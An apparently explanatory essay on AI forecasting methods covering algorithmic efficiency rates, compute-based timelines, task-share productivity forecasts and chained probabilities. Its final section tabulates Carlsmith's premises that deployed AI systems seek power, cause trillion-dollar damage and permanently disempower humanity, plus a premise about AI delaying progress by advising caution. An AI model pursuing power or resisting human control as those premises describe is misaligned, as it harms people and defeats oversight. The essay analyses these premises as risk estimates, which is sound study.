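Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three growth rates. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold growth a year. Much of this spread arises because some estimates measure catch-up efficiency and others measure frontier efficiency. Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Frontier efficiency is the contribution of better methods to the best model anyone can train.

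Catching up with the best model is often easier than building it, because a developer can train a smaller model on its output, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3 per cent of its training compute. The first developer to reach a new level of capability can't do this, because it has no better model to copy.

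Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to estimate the frontier rate. They first used results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to give each of 179 models a single capability score C. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shares its methods. The average was 0.168. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

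Estimates that each used a single Llama generation were 4, 5 and 20 times a year. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from k. When the researchers followed the models with the best methods for their time (the highest b), whether or not those models set capability records, the central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

MIRI's figure of 16 to 60 is for catch-up. As a check, MIRI compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to about a 40-fold reduction per year. But the later model also wrote much longer answers, so running it took more compute, which offset some of the saving in training.

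Catch-up rates are also very sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5¹²) in a year, so it is more plausible that Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently. On the Rosetta Stone data, a direct catch-up method gave a central estimate of 10× a year, with individual results from 2× to 400×. The change of question can explain some of the gap between 6 and 60, but noise and the choice of models matter too.

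Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 3x a year is lower partly because it mostly leaves out post-training. Recalculating it with updated data widened its 95 per cent interval to between 1.5x and 64x a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is now 10x a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can be similar without supporting one another, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. The last comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studies the cost of running a model, so it does not belong in a product of factors that describes training. That paper finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and it attributes about 3-fold a year to algorithms after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs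 Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives intervals for this rate and for the rate in image recognition.

| What the estimate measures | Times per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to recognise images equally well | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Compute to predict text equally well, main training run only | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Contribution to record-setting models (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 6 | 1 to 50 |
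| All training, including post-training (Anson Ho's judgment) | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Catch-up with existing models (MIRI's overall judgment) | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Cost of running a model at a given score on science questions, algorithms only | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |

Even the frontier estimates may be misleading. At 10 times a year, efficiency would have grown about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models' algorithms are not that different. Ho thinks most of the gain came from better training data. Methods also vary between companies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differed by up to 61 times in the compute they needed to reach a given capability. Forecasters who fit a trend as if every developer used the same methods can mistake those differences for progress.

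A forecast of when someone will first reach a new capability should use the frontier rate. The catch-up rate applies to questions such as when a small company can train a model as good as today's best. If the company's budget buys a hundredth of the necessary compute, it must wait 4.2 years at a rate of 3 times a year, 1.7 years at 16 times or 1.1 years at 60 times, assuming the budget buys no more compute later.

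### From growth rates to a date

Let B be the effective compute of today's largest run, R the requirement, and G the sum of the factors' growth rates in log points per year. If the rates stay constant, effective compute after T years is B × e^(GT). Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(R / B) / G

Suppose a capability requires 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run. The gap is ln 1,000, or 6.91 log points.

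| Growth in compute × algorithms | G | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap | Shift if the requirement is wrong by 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 | 2.71 | 2.55 years | 0.85 years |
| 5 × 6 | 3.40 | 2.03 years | 0.68 years |
| 5 × 10 | 3.91 | 1.77 years | 0.59 years |

Using MIRI's catch-up rate of 60 by mistake would give 1.21 years, less than half the first answer.

A tenfold error in the requirement R always moves the date by ln 10 / G, however far off the capability is. An error in the growth rate G changes T by the same percentage whatever the gap, so it moves the date by more years when the gap is large. With a millionfold gap, raising algorithmic progress from 3 to 6 times a year brings the date forward by a little over a year, twice as much as with a thousandfold gap.

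A small percentage increase in one growth rate, g, reduces T by that percentage times g / G, the rate's share of G. With growth factors of 3.5 for spending, 1.49 for chips and 3 for algorithms, the rates are 1.25, 0.40 and 1.10 log points, or 46, 14 and 40 per cent of G. If the forecast date is two and a half years away, raising one rate by a tenth brings the date forward by about 40 days for spending, 13 for chips or 35 for algorithms.

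Researchers disagree about these shares. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates that software contributes a factor of 6.3 a year and compute a factor of 4.5, which makes software 55 per cent of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* points to a much smaller share. At the frontier, compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers added a factor of 7.5. The shared improvements are 19 per cent of the total in log points, though this leaves out each developer's private methods.

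The shares matter most if compute stops growing. If algorithms continue at the same pace, the wait becomes 1.8 times as long if they supply 55 per cent of G, and 5.2 times as long if they supply 19 per cent. Both multiples may be too low, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past algorithmic gains have mostly favoured larger training runs.

The formula also needs adjusting when a factor reaches a limit. Suppose spending grows 3.5-fold a year for two years and then stays flat, while chips and algorithms keep improving. A thousandfold gap then takes 2.9 years to close instead of 2.5, and a millionfold gap takes 7.6 years instead of 5.0. Cotra and Epoch AI had to include such limits because their forecasts ran for decades.

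### From effective compute to a capability that matters

The requirement, R, is usually the least reliable part of the forecast. Genewein and colleagues consider growth in compute fairly easy to extrapolate but its effect on capabilities hard to predict. Cotra's lowest and highest values for R were 17 orders of magnitude apart. Crossing that range would take 43 years at the roughly 2.5-fold annual growth she assumed after 2025, but 14 years at 15-fold growth. Faster growth therefore narrows the range of possible dates even if R remains just as uncertain.

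A forecaster can narrow the range by choosing a capability that researchers already measure. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that effective training compute determines it. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability score predicted it fairly well, explaining 85 per cent of the variation in its logarithm:

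time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Combined with their equation for C, this makes the time horizon proportional to effective compute raised to the power 3.69 × 0.168, or 0.62. A tenfold longer horizon would then require about 41 times the effective compute. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year (5 × 6), that would take 1.1 years.

The required increase in effective compute depends heavily on k. It is 23 times for the Llama generation with the highest k, 0.20, and 180 times for the one with the lowest, 0.12. But the forecast time barely changes, at 1.0 and 1.1 years, because the lower k also implies faster algorithmic progress, 20 times a year instead of 4. Both rates come from the same record of scores rising over time, which largely determines the forecast date.

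A forecaster who expects the trend to continue could therefore extrapolate the scores directly. They rose by about 0.55 a year, which again gives 1.1 years for a tenfold longer horizon. Splitting progress into compute and algorithms becomes useful when growth in one of them is likely to change. The researchers' central estimate is that scores would rise by only 0.3 a year if training compute stopped growing, so the same gain would take 2.1 years. Their range for that rate is 0.1 to 0.5, so the gain could take from about 1.2 to 6 years.

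The relationship between compute and capability can also shift. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the same method, has risen 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Ho noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a forecast based on training compute leaves out.

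A single score also hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tested geography from images. Developers can also train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. A forecaster interested in scientific research or job losses has to estimate how benchmark results relate to them, and has less data for this than for the growth rate of any factor in the product.

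## Building an economic forecast from task shares and savings

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity estimate what share of work tasks AI will change and how much it will save on each one, then multiply the two. Published forecasts range from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point of extra growth a year. Because the forecasts share a formula, a reader can trace most of the disagreement to particular factors.

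### From one task to the whole economy

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 per cent of a country's costs, and new software makes it 10 per cent cheaper. The country can then produce the same output with 0.5 per cent fewer resources, so its total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by about 0.5 per cent.

Hulten's theorem (1978) generalises this example. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, TFP rises by the task's share of GDP times the percentage fall in its cost. Firms may also gain by rearranging their work to use more of the cheaper task. The theorem leaves this gain out because it is close to zero when the change is small and firms had already chosen the most profitable mix. When the savings are large, the gain may be too large to ignore.

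Adding up the gains from every task that AI affects gives

TFP gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving

Forecasters usually split each of these into two factors:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of all work that AI could speed up substantially. The profitable share is the part of that exposed work where using AI is worth the cost. The labour saving is the fall in labour costs on those tasks, and the labour share is the part of their total cost that pays for labour. If labour is half the cost of a task, AI that cuts labour costs by 30 per cent makes the task 15 per cent cheaper.

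### Acemoglu's forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, calculated the gain over ten years as

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The first two factors multiply to 4.6 per cent of GDP, and the last two to a cost saving of 14.4 per cent. Multiplying these two results implies that total factor productivity (TFP) would be 0.66 per cent higher after ten years than it would have been without recent AI, which is about 0.066 percentage points of extra growth a year.

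| Factor | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | GPT-4's ratings of 19,265 work tasks, weighted by US wages from 2019 to 2022 |
| Profitable share | 23% | A 2024 study of the cost of automating tasks with computer vision |
| Labour saving | 27% | The average of two studies from 2023, one on writing (40%) and one on customer service (14%) |
| Labour share | 0.535 | US industry accounts from 2018 to 2022 |

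The exposed share depends on a cut-off. The ratings estimated how much of each task AI could affect, and Acemoglu counted a task only if the estimate was more than 50 per cent. He also treated the exposed share of wages as if it were a share of GDP.

Of the forecast's factors, the 23 per cent is the poorest measure of what it represents. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, but Acemoglu applied it to every exposed task, including writing and programming. He acknowledged that this was "not an innocuous step" and that he had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI. The study also estimated that if the cost of computer vision fell by 10 per cent a year, about 30 per cent of the tasks would be worth automating within ten years. Using that share would raise the TFP gain to about 0.9 per cent.

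Acemoglu's average excludes a third experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant built a small web server 55.8 per cent faster. He thought the task was too narrow and too well suited to the assistant to represent other work. Including it would have raised the labour saving to 36 per cent and the TFP gain to 0.89 per cent.

An earlier draft gave 0.71 per cent (its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024). A labour share of 0.57 instead of 0.535 would account for the difference.

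Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 per cent is probably too high. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms may need many years to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Another criticism is that the estimate is too low because his inputs are out of date. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* forecasts a decade of growth, but it relies on a writing experiment that used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and a programming experiment that used a version of GPT-3. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether many exposure estimates from 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing. It also objects that Acemoglu's total leaves out new kinds of work, improvements to tasks that machines already do, and faster scientific research.

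A forecaster can answer the objection about old evidence by replacing the 23 or 27 per cent with a newer figure. But changing the values of the four factors would not capture the gain from a new scientific discovery, because the formula covers only savings on existing tasks.

### Anthropic's forecast

In November 2025, Anthropic published a much higher estimate. Its researchers sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut task time by around 80 per cent.

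The researchers matched the conversations to a standard US list of work tasks. They weighted each task by the share of time that workers in an occupation spend on it, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of US wages. They counted tasks missing from the sample as having no saving. They assumed that within ten years everyone would use AI for all the other tasks, and that the models would not improve further.

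The result was an extra 1.8 per cent a year in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. This is larger than the gain in TFP because higher TFP also makes investment more profitable, so firms buy more equipment and each hour of work produces more. In the standard calculation, the gain in TFP equals the gain in labour productivity times the labour share.

Anthropic's page gives a labour share of 0.64 and a TFP gain of 1.1 per cent a year, or more precisely 1.08. These figures are slightly inconsistent with the labour productivity gain of 1.8 per cent a year. Multiplying 1.8 by 0.64 gives 1.15, while a TFP gain of 1.08 implies a labour share of 0.60. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because 1.08 divided by 0.64 is 1.69, which rounds to 1.7.

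The choice of measure has a larger effect on comparisons with Acemoglu. Anthropic's TFP estimate is about 16 times his, or 17 times using the rounded figure of 1.1. Dividing Anthropic's labour productivity figure of 1.8 by his TFP figure of 0.066 gives 27, but that ratio mixes two measures.

### Where the gap comes from

Anthropic's researchers added up savings task by task, so they did not publish a single figure for the share of work affected, but it can be estimated from their result. Labour productivity rises by 0.18 log points over ten years, and a typical affected task contributes 1.61, the natural logarithm of a fivefold speedup. Dividing 0.18 by 1.61 suggests that the affected tasks make up about 11 per cent of wages.

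| Factor | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 20% | 11% (implied) | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| Share of that work where people use AI | 23% | 100% | 4.35 | 1.47 |
| Time saved on each task | 27% | 80% | 2.96 | 1.09 |
| Counting the saving as a logarithm | 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.60 (implied) | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 10.8% | 16.3 | 2.79 |

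Universal adoption accounts for 1.47 of the gap's 2.79 log points, more than any other factor. But it overlaps with the share of work AI could affect. Acemoglu's 20 per cent covers tasks that AI might do, whether or not anyone would pay for it. Anthropic's 11 per cent covers tasks for which people already use Claude, so it already excludes many unprofitable ones. It is therefore fairer to combine the two factors and compare Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent of work with Anthropic's 11 per cent. That difference contributes 0.89 log points, about a third of the gap.

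Most of the rest comes from the savings. Acemoglu counts a task that takes 27 per cent less time as a saving of 0.27. Anthropic takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two times, so a task that takes 80 per cent less time counts as 1.61 instead of 0.80. The two measures are close for modest savings, since 27 per cent less time would count as 0.31 on Anthropic's, but they differ greatly for large ones. On Anthropic's measure, a saving of 95 per cent counts as 3.0 and one of 99 per cent as 4.6, while Acemoglu's can never exceed 1. Using the logarithm amounts to assuming that as a task gets cheaper, people do enough more of it to keep its share of spending the same.

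The contributions of the larger saving and the logarithm depend on the order in which they are applied. In the table, the saving rises to 80 per cent before the logarithm is taken. If the logarithm were taken first, at a saving of 27 per cent, it would contribute only 0.15 log points and the larger saving would contribute 1.63. The total is 1.79 in either order.

Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, also compares the factors and attributes nearly the whole gap between the two forecasts to the speedups. Adhikari reports that AI affects 18 to 20 per cent of work, measured by wages, in both forecasts, and that Anthropic's speedups are 9- to 12-fold. But those inputs would give labour productivity growth of 4 to 5 points a year, far more than Anthropic's 1.8. Either the share of work or the typical speedup in Anthropic's calculation must be smaller than Adhikari reports.

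AI may well save less than 80 per cent of the time in practice, because the estimate could not include the time users spent checking or rewriting Claude's work after the conversation ended. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and another 18 minutes to check. The saving falls from 80 to 60 per cent, and the logarithm from 1.61 to 0.92. If this were true of every task, the forecast would fall from 1.8 to about 1.0 points a year.

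Anthropic notes that randomised trials have found time savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent, and in some cases a loss. Better models may explain some of the difference, since many of the trials tested older ones. Selection probably explains some too, because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well.

The only test of Claude's time estimates against measured times used software tasks. On 1,000 of them, the rank correlation with actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers' own. This is a respectable result, since Claude had only each task's title and description. But the test covered only the estimates of how long work takes without AI, and the saving depends just as much on the estimates of how long people take with AI.

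### Adding reliability and bottlenecks

Anthropic revised the forecast in January 2026. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Before any adjustment, each sample again gave 1.8 points a year.

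That agreement is weak evidence for the figure. A larger sample contains many more rare tasks, and the researchers had to decide which to include. They chose a minimum of 200 observations per task because it reproduced the earlier forecast of 1.8 points a year. Without this minimum, the forecast would have been about 5 points. This choice changes the result by a factor of 2.8, more than any of their later adjustments for reliability.

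To account for reliability, they multiplied each task's time saving by the share of Claude's attempts that succeeded. Claude itself judged whether each attempt succeeded. This adjustment lowered the forecast from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year with the Claude.ai data and to 1.0 with the API data.

The researchers then allowed for bottlenecks. For example, a teacher who prepares lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. They modeled this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. The original forecast implicitly sets it to 1. When it is below 1, the tasks that AI speeds up least limit how much the whole job speeds up.

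| Elasticity of substitution between tasks in a job | Adjusted for success rate? | Claude.ai, points a year | API, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | Yes | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Together, the two adjustments lower the forecast by less than their separate effects would suggest. On Claude.ai, the success rate alone cuts the forecast by a third, and bottlenecks alone cut it by half. Applying one cut after the other would leave 0.6 points, but the researchers' figure is 0.8. If slow tasks are already holding a job back, losing part of a large speedup on other tasks reduces the forecast less.

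Appel and colleagues also tried an elasticity of 1.5, at which workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most. Without adjusting for the success rate, this raised the forecast to between 2.2 and 2.6 percentage points a year. They did not estimate which elasticity is right, so the results show only how much the forecast depends on it. They applied bottlenecks only within occupations. If a slow occupation can hold back others, as a shortage of electricians can delay a data centre, the gain could be smaller still.

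With a labour share of 0.60, the 0.8 and 0.6 points in the table's last row correspond to TFP gains of 0.48 and 0.36 points a year, still five to seven times Acemoglu's forecast.

### Other forecasts with the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept all four of Acemoglu's factors but read the evidence differently:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

That is 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. Measured in log points, nearly half of the difference comes from tripling the exposed share. Another third comes from raising the profitable share to 50 per cent, on the assumption that computing costs would keep falling by 22 per cent a year. Most of the rest comes from the larger labour saving.

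Aghion and Bunel take their exposed share of 60 per cent from a study of the abilities that jobs require, while Acemoglu takes his 20 per cent from ratings of individual tasks. Combining such a broad measure with a high labour saving is questionable, because a wider definition of exposure brings in tasks that AI helps with less. The average saving should therefore fall, but Aghion and Bunel raised it from 27 to 40 per cent.

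They also gave a range for each factor except the labour share. The forecast is 0.07 points a year with every factor at its low end and 1.24 with every factor at its high end. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it comes from one chosen scenario. If each factor were equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the mean would be 0.43 and the median even lower.

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) changed both Acemoglu's formula and his numbers. They multiplied a saving of 30 per cent by the exposed share and by the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. They left out the labour share, arguing that a worker who finishes a task sooner also frees the computer and the office space. That choice alone nearly doubles the cost saving compared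 with Acemoglu's approach.

They based their adoption forecasts on how earlier technologies spread. AI might spread as slowly as electricity, as fast as mobile phones, or at a pace in between, like computers and the internet. In the United States, between 30 and about 60 per cent of firms would then use AI in 2034, and this would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The range for Italy and Japan is lower, at 0.2 to 0.8 points, because fewer of their firms are likely to use AI and less of their output comes from finance, software and professional services.

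*Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD paper, estimated a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) made separate projections for 65 US industries and found a gain of up to 0.9 points a year. They also modelled how industries with slow productivity growth can take up a larger share of the economy and so slow aggregate productivity growth.

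| Forecast | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year | Main change from Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.066 | 0.12 | |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | Links between industries |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 1.2 | More exposed tasks, more of them profitable |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US, 2025 | not given | 0.4 to 1.3 | Higher adoption, no labour share |
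| Filippucci and colleagues, US, 2026 | up to 0.9 | not given | Separate projections for 65 industries |
| Anthropic | 1.08 | 1.8 | Universal adoption, larger savings |
| Appel and colleagues, with success rates | 0.6 to 0.7 | 1.0 to 1.2 | As above, less failed attempts |

The labour productivity figures for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel are their TFP gains divided by their labour shares. The TFP figures for Appel and colleagues assume a labour share of 0.60.

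Most of these forecasts lie between 0.25 and 1.1 points of TFP growth a year, but their agreement is less reassuring because they share sources. Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel, and the OECD economists all take their savings from the same few experiments and their exposure estimates from overlapping studies. Methods that don't use task shares provide a better check. Aghion and Bunel compared AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year in Europe as electricity spread in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom around 2000. The economist Jonathan Haskel instead worked from investment in software, research and data. According to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*, the announcement of a talk he gave in 2026, his central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in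 the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

### Averages across unlike tasks

All these forecasts average over tasks that differ greatly. In Anthropic's data, AI saved about 20 per cent of the time needed to check diagnostic images and about 95 per cent of the time needed to compile information from reports. Multiplying the average of one factor by the average of another gives the right answer only if the two factors are uncorrelated across tasks.

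Suppose a job is half routine emails and half legal research. AI saves a lot of time on the research when it succeeds, but it often fails, and a failed attempt saves no time.

| Task | Time saved if AI succeeds | Success rate | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Legal research | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Average | 50% | 65% | 25% |

Multiplying the two averages, 50 and 65 per cent, gives a saving of 32.5 per cent. The correct figure is 25 per cent, the average of the last column. Multiplying the averages overstates the saving by almost a third because AI fails most often on the tasks where it would save the most. If the success rates were swapped, the correct figure would be 40 per cent, and multiplying the averages would understate it.

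The difference between the two calculations is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of products = product of averages + covariance

The covariance is calculated by multiplying each task's difference from the average saving by its difference from the average success rate, then averaging the results. Here both tasks give −7.5 percentage points, so the average is also −7.5, which is the gap between 32.5 and 25.

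Appel and colleagues found the same pattern in real conversations, where tasks that required more education had larger speedups but lower success rates. They avoided the error by multiplying the two for each task before averaging. On Claude.ai, the error would have made little difference because success rates varied so little, from about 70 per cent on the simplest tasks to 66 per cent on college-level ones. Adjusting for success reduced the forecast to 67 per cent of its original value.

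A correlation between savings and adoption could matter more, and it would usually work in the opposite direction, because firms will probably adopt AI first where it saves the most. Suppose AI would save 60 per cent of the labour on a quarter of exposed tasks and 16 per cent on the rest, for an average of 27 per cent. If firms adopt it only for the quarter with the larger saving, the saving across all exposed tasks is 0.25 × 60 per cent, or 15 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives 0.25 × 27 per cent, or less than 7 per cent.

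Acemoglu's 27 per cent saving comes from experiments on writing and customer service, where AI was already known to work. If that figure is closer to the saving on the best tasks, the forecast already allows for firms choosing those tasks. If it were the average saving on all exposed tasks, the forecast would be too low, because firms would choose the tasks with larger savings.

Averaging speedups causes a related problem, because a forecast that adds up logarithms should average the logarithms of the speedups instead. For two equally important tasks with speedups of 2 and 20, this gives the same result as a speedup of 6.3 on both. Using their average speedup of 11 would overstate the gain by 30 per cent.

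When there is too little data to calculate every task separately, a forecaster can group similar tasks. In a second version of his forecast, Acemoglu separated easy tasks, where it is clear whether the work has succeeded, from hard ones such as diagnosing a persistent cough, where the right answer depends on context and AI has to learn from people who may be wrong. He kept the labour saving of 27 per cent for easy tasks and used 7 per cent for hard ones, which lowered the total gain by about a quarter. The 7 per cent was his own judgment, because AI had not yet affected most hard tasks and nobody had measured the savings on them.

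## Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps

Forecasters often estimate the probability of an event by multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps that must happen first, a method known as the chain rule. A common mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities, which are each step's chances before anyone knows how the earlier steps turned out.

### A hidden common cause

Suppose a company must complete five steps to open a data centre on schedule: get a permit, connect to the grid, finish the building, obtain its chips and get the cooling system working. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of success if the company is competent and a 30 per cent chance if it is incompetent. An outsider considers the two cases equally likely, and so gives any single step a 60 per cent chance of success.

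Multiplying the average probability of 0.6 over five steps gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent. But a competent company completes all five steps 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), and an incompetent one 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). The true probability is the average of those two figures, 29.6 per cent, which is nearly four times the first estimate.

The first calculation fails because each success is evidence that the company is competent. Once the permit arrives, the chance that the company is competent rises from 50 to 75 per cent, which makes the next step more likely.

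| Step | Chance the company is competent, given earlier successes | Probability of this step | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Grid connection | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| Building | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| Chips | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| Cooling | 99% | 89% | 30% |

These steps are correlated because they share a cause, not because one causes another. A permit, for example, doesn't make the chips arrive sooner. The economic forecasts had the same covariance problem, but here multiplying the averages gives too low an answer, because all five probabilities are high in one case and low in the other. The error grows with the number of steps. With ten steps, multiplying the averages gives 0.6 per cent, but the correct answer is 17 per cent.

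### Two published chains

The six steps Hickman used come from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith multiplied his own probabilities for these steps and got about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2070, though he stressed that the inputs were very uncertain. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

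| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
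| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought dangerous AI was more likely than Carlsmith did, but they also thought humanity was much more likely to contain it. They disagreed with him about the last premise too, which he considers more a question of ethics than of forecasting.

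Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply a longer chain of probabilities and get an even lower number in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of such AI by 2043 between about 10 and 45 per cent.

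| Step by 2043, given the ones before it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Industry massively expands its production of chips and power | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
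| AI doesn't itself cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

No single step makes the product small. If the third step were certain instead of 16 per cent likely, the product would still be only 2.5 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they defend theirs against two objections. The first is that they overlooked other routes to AGI. They reply that their steps don't assume any particular algorithm, although they do assume that AGI will run on semiconductor chips. The second is that their probabilities are unconditional. They reply that several would be quite different if they were unconditional. They think chip factories are much more likely to expand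 quickly in a world that is close to transformative AGI. They also think war and regulation are more likely in that world, because rival states and workers would feel threatened, so conditioning can lower a probability as well as raise it.

Their third and fifth steps both depend on how much computation AGI needs. If it needs little, it is cheap to run and the world has to build fewer chips. They base the requirement on the human brain, which they estimate performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. They give a wide range around this estimate, and they say that their 46 per cent for chips and power takes the earlier steps into account. But if AGI became cheap to run, that would be strong evidence that it needs less computation than they expected, and 46 per cent seems low in that case.

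Both chains are historical examples, and neither is a good guide to the current probability of either event.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the way long chains of steps can make an event look unlikely. Carlsmith cites him and lists three possible causes: people may not update enough on the earlier premises, they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false.

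One superforecaster's answers are a likely example of the failure to update. They multiply to 0.007 per cent, but the same person put the overall probability at 5 per cent. The answers to the last three premises were 7, 5 and 6 per cent, which look like estimates of the total chance of getting that far. If there is a 7 per cent chance that AI does a trillion dollars of damage and a 5 per cent chance that it disempowers humanity, the probability of the second given the first is 5/7, or 71 per cent. Entering 5 per cent instead makes the product 14 times too low.

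The group's medians also multiply to less than the median overall estimate (0.2 per cent compared with 1 per cent). This is weaker evidence, because the product of several medians usually differs from the median of the products, even if every forecaster reasons perfectly.

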